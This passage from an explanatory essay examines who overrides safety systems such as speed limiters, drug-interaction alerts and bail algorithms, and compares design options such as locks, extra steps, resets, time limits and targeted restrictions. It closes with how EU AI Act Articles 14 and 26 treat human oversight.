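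All three would look equally successful in a report on override rates, but the lock prevents 15 additional crashes, while deterring the normal-risk group prevents only 3. Unfortunately, the normal-risk group is probably the easiest to deter, because people with no strong reason to override are the first to stop, just as the safest drivers were the first to wear seat belts.

A design can be better even if it leaves more people overriding. If the authorities lock the limiter on for only five of the high-risk drivers, the override rate is 15% and the loss is 25%. Deterring all ten normal-risk drivers from overriding gives a lower override rate, 10%, but a larger loss, 36%.

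The lock's advantage depends on identifying the high-risk overriders and installing the device in their cars. If it reaches only six of the ten, the loss is 21%, the same as with a mild deterrent that works on half of each group. If it reaches 34% of them, the share of first-time offenders who had alcohol interlocks in Washington State, the loss is 31%, so a lock that misses most of its targets is worse than the mild deterrent.

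These figures count every override as a loss, although some are correct, as the warfarin trial showed. A target based on the override rate rewards designers for preventing the correct ones too.

### Changes that affect every user

Most design changes apply to everyone who has the safeguard, but they don't affect everyone equally.

Reducing false alarms mainly affects people who override because the safeguard is wrong. *Stakeholder perspectives on the adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance* (Day, Norman and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of British drivers in which concern about a limiter's safety and a wish to drive faster and enjoy driving both predicted an intention to override it. More accurate maps could reassure the worried drivers but would not persuade those who want to speed.

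Override rates also changed only modestly at the hospital that removed irrelevant drug alerts. But reducing false alarms would be worthwhile even if the rate stayed the same, because each false alarm wastes time and may lead people to ignore the next warning. When people have fewer innocent reasons to override, the remaining overrides are also better evidence of who is taking risks. However, a filter could remove true warnings along with the false ones.

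*Extra steps* deter people who have only a weak reason to override. American drivers left lane systems on more often when the control was in a menu, and the phone call in the Philadelphia trial halved overrides. A determined person will take the extra steps, especially if the setting then lasts for months. No study of these systems appears to have compared the risk of people who persist with that of people who give up, so harm could fall much less than overrides do.

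An extra step can also deter the wrong people. A busy doctor with a good reason for an order may abandon it, while an overconfident one completes the step. A step that brings in someone with relevant knowledge, such as a pharmacist who can approve the order immediately, is better than one that only takes time.

Automatic return to "on" helps most with drivers who switch a safeguard off for one difficult stretch and then forget to switch it back on. The European rule that restores emergency braking and lane keeping each time the car starts works this way. A reset probably helps explain why drivers in the British trials overrode their limiter much less than Jamson's drivers did. But it does little to prevent deliberate speeding, because drivers can press the button again whenever they want to go faster. The British drivers overrode the limiter more often as the months passed.

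A time limit is a more promising way to curb deliberate speeding. Merging or avoiding a hazard takes seconds, while a driver who wants to go 90 mph usually wants to keep going that fast. New York's fleet limiter could be overridden for only 15 seconds per press, and it still prevented most instances of severe speeding. Private drivers, however, have no employer checking on them and might press the button repeatedly.

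Virginia and Washington State prevent this with a quota, but a driver who has used up the month's three overrides has none left for an emergency. A limit on total minutes could cause the same problem. One solution would be to allow further overrides but report them to the court, which would let drivers act in an emergency while discouraging frequent use.

Requiring a reason for an override takes honest people a few seconds and barely hinders anyone willing to choose a reason at random. Many drug-alert systems already require one, but in the primary-care study of interaction alerts, doctors often failed to take the precautions they had promised. There seems to be no good evidence on whether asking for a reason changes who overrides.

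The reasons doctors give for overrides would be more useful if the software acted on them. When a doctor chooses "will monitor", the software could order the blood test at once and flag the patient if nobody takes the sample. This would affect the doctors who say they will monitor but don't, without delaying the prescription.

### Measures aimed at particular people

*Reviewing frequent overriders* is the obvious way to find harmful selection, and Penda Health's experience suggests that feedback can work. Its clinicians left far fewer red warnings unresolved after they were coached and compared with their peers, although better software may have helped and the worst performers later got worse again.

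Override counts are also a poor way to choose whom to review. In Boston, the people who overrode kidney alerts most frequently were right about as often as their colleagues, and the better and weaker bail judges overrode at similar rates. Reviewers should examine a sample of each person's overrides, and some of the advice they accepted, before deciding that the person is the problem. Disciplining doctors for the number alone would mostly teach them to accept alerts, including wrong ones.

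Restricting high-risk users relies on evidence other than their overrides, such as a drink-driving conviction. Of the measures in this group, it has the strongest support, mainly from alcohol interlocks. The example of 100 drivers also shows why it can be reasonable to restrict only some people. Locking the limiter on prevents 1.5 crashes for each high-risk driver and 0.3 for each normal-risk driver. A lock will sometimes cause harm by blocking an override the driver needed, but it can cause five times as much of that harm for a high-risk driver as for a normal-risk one before it stops being worthwhile.

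The opposite measure would give wider discretion to people whose overrides are usually right. The best argument for it is that the better judges' overrides in the bail study improved on the algorithm. No court appears to have tried giving only such judges the power to override.

Rating individuals also takes a lot of data. The judges in that study had about 600 cases each, and the researchers still could not rate each judge reliably. A doctor who sees twenty kidney alerts a year would need about 30 years to see as many.

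Varying discretion by type of decision is more practical, because a hospital can combine evidence from all its doctors. If nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug alerts are appropriate, the hospital could remove the alerts or let clinicians dismiss them freely. It could ask for a pharmacist's agreement to overrides of kidney alerts if nearly all of those are wrong. The hospital should check its own evidence first, because kidney overrides were mostly wrong in one of the earlier studies and mostly right in another.

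A company that uses AI agents could similarly require the automatic check on live systems but let programmers switch it off in an isolated test environment. The restriction would depend on how risky the situation is, so nobody would need to rate the programmers.

### Public acceptance, fairness and privacy

A hard stop may protect nobody if the public rejects it. The Transportation Research Board warned, with the 1974 interlock in mind, that people can defeat an intrusive device by disabling it, buying a different car or pressuring politicians, and that its effectiveness may then fall to zero.

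The same tension affects speed limiters today. Day and colleagues cite an estimate that universal use of a limiter without an override could cut serious road injuries in Britain by up to 29%. The figure is 12% with an override and 3% for a system that only warns. By this estimate, the ability to override removes about 59% of the gain. A draft of the European rules would have required a limiter that intervenes but lets drivers override it. The final version lets carmakers fit a system that only warns.

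These figures also suggest how many drivers could refuse a strict limiter before it lost its safety advantage. If drivers could choose whether to have one, and all were equally risky, a limiter without an override would need to be in 41% of cars (12/29) to match the safety benefit of an overridable limiter in every car. The required share would be higher if the riskiest drivers refused it. Day and colleagues interviewed 60 British specialists. About three quarters favoured fitting some form of speed assistance, but only a third preferred one that intervenes. They usually saw it as a tool for drivers who already mostly obey the law.

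Targeting high-risk drivers avoids imposing a hard stop on everyone, but it can miss dangerous people and burden others. New York's cameras identify the vehicle, not the driver, so a limiter may restrict a parent because their son speeds. Drivers who often pass school-zone cameras are more likely to reach 16 violations than equally fast drivers on other roads. The law exempts taxis, government vehicles and commercial vehicles that several people regularly drive. These exemptions protect some innocent drivers but also leave out some people who drive for many hours a day.

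Court orders identify the driver more reliably, but they depend on whom the police stop and on how well the driver's lawyer bargains. A Virginia judge may consider that a defendant installed a limiter before trial, and a defence lawyer told Boleman that he would encourage clients to do so. Installing one before trial is easier for people with money and good advice.

Cost can also be unfair to poorer drivers and may lead them to avoid the device. Streetsblog NYC reports that a limiter and its installation cost up to $1,500, although most programmes rent limiters out. New York plans to offer interest-free payments and free devices for people on low incomes. Virginia helps people who cannot pay. Under the Code of the District of Columbia, the city covers one year of costs after a first conviction for people with very low incomes.

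A device that records where and how fast someone drives also creates a privacy risk. Virginia requires an electronic log that can reach the agency in charge within 24 hours. New York requires encryption, bans the sale of the data and keeps the data out of court except to check whether the driver is complying. To measure selective override, researchers need records of who overrides, when and with what result, so restricting the data to compliance checks could make it impossible to learn whether the limiters prevent crashes. Releasing the records to independent researchers without names or exact locations would reduce this conflict, though detailed driving records are hard to make anonymous.

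### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European AI law addresses the opposite concern, that people will be unable or unwilling to overrule a machine. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply *high-risk* systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This legal category includes many AI medical devices and AI that helps authorities judge whether someone will reoffend.

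The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

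The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 delayed them. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists, such as those in criminal justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't cover many of the safeguards that people override most. Cars come under separate vehicle rules. Drug alerts that follow fixed, human-written rules probably don't meet the Act's definition of AI, and coding agents are not usually high-risk systems.

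Article 14 does not address who will use the power to override, or how well. One reason is that it mainly regulates design, and a supplier cannot know in advance which judge or doctor will use the product. Another is that it was written to guard against errors by the machine. Under this approach, a person who accepts all of the machine's advice has clearly failed, but one who rejects good advice is exercising the control that the law protects.

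Article 26 comes closer to addressing the question, because it requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But general qualifications may not identify people who override well, and they did not among the American bail judges. A court could therefore meet both requirements and still have its judges' overrides erase the whole benefit of the algorithm.

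The Act still allows better designs. Organisations choose who oversees the system, so they could choose people whose past overrides proved right. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which could help them compare overrides with outcomes, although six months is short for a measure such as reoffending. A hospital could probably require a second clinician to agree before anyone overrides a critical alert, as long as someone with that authority is always available.

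The Act itself requires a second person in one situation. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two qualified people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. This guards against accepting a wrong match, but the Act has no equivalent rule to guard against rejecting a correct one.
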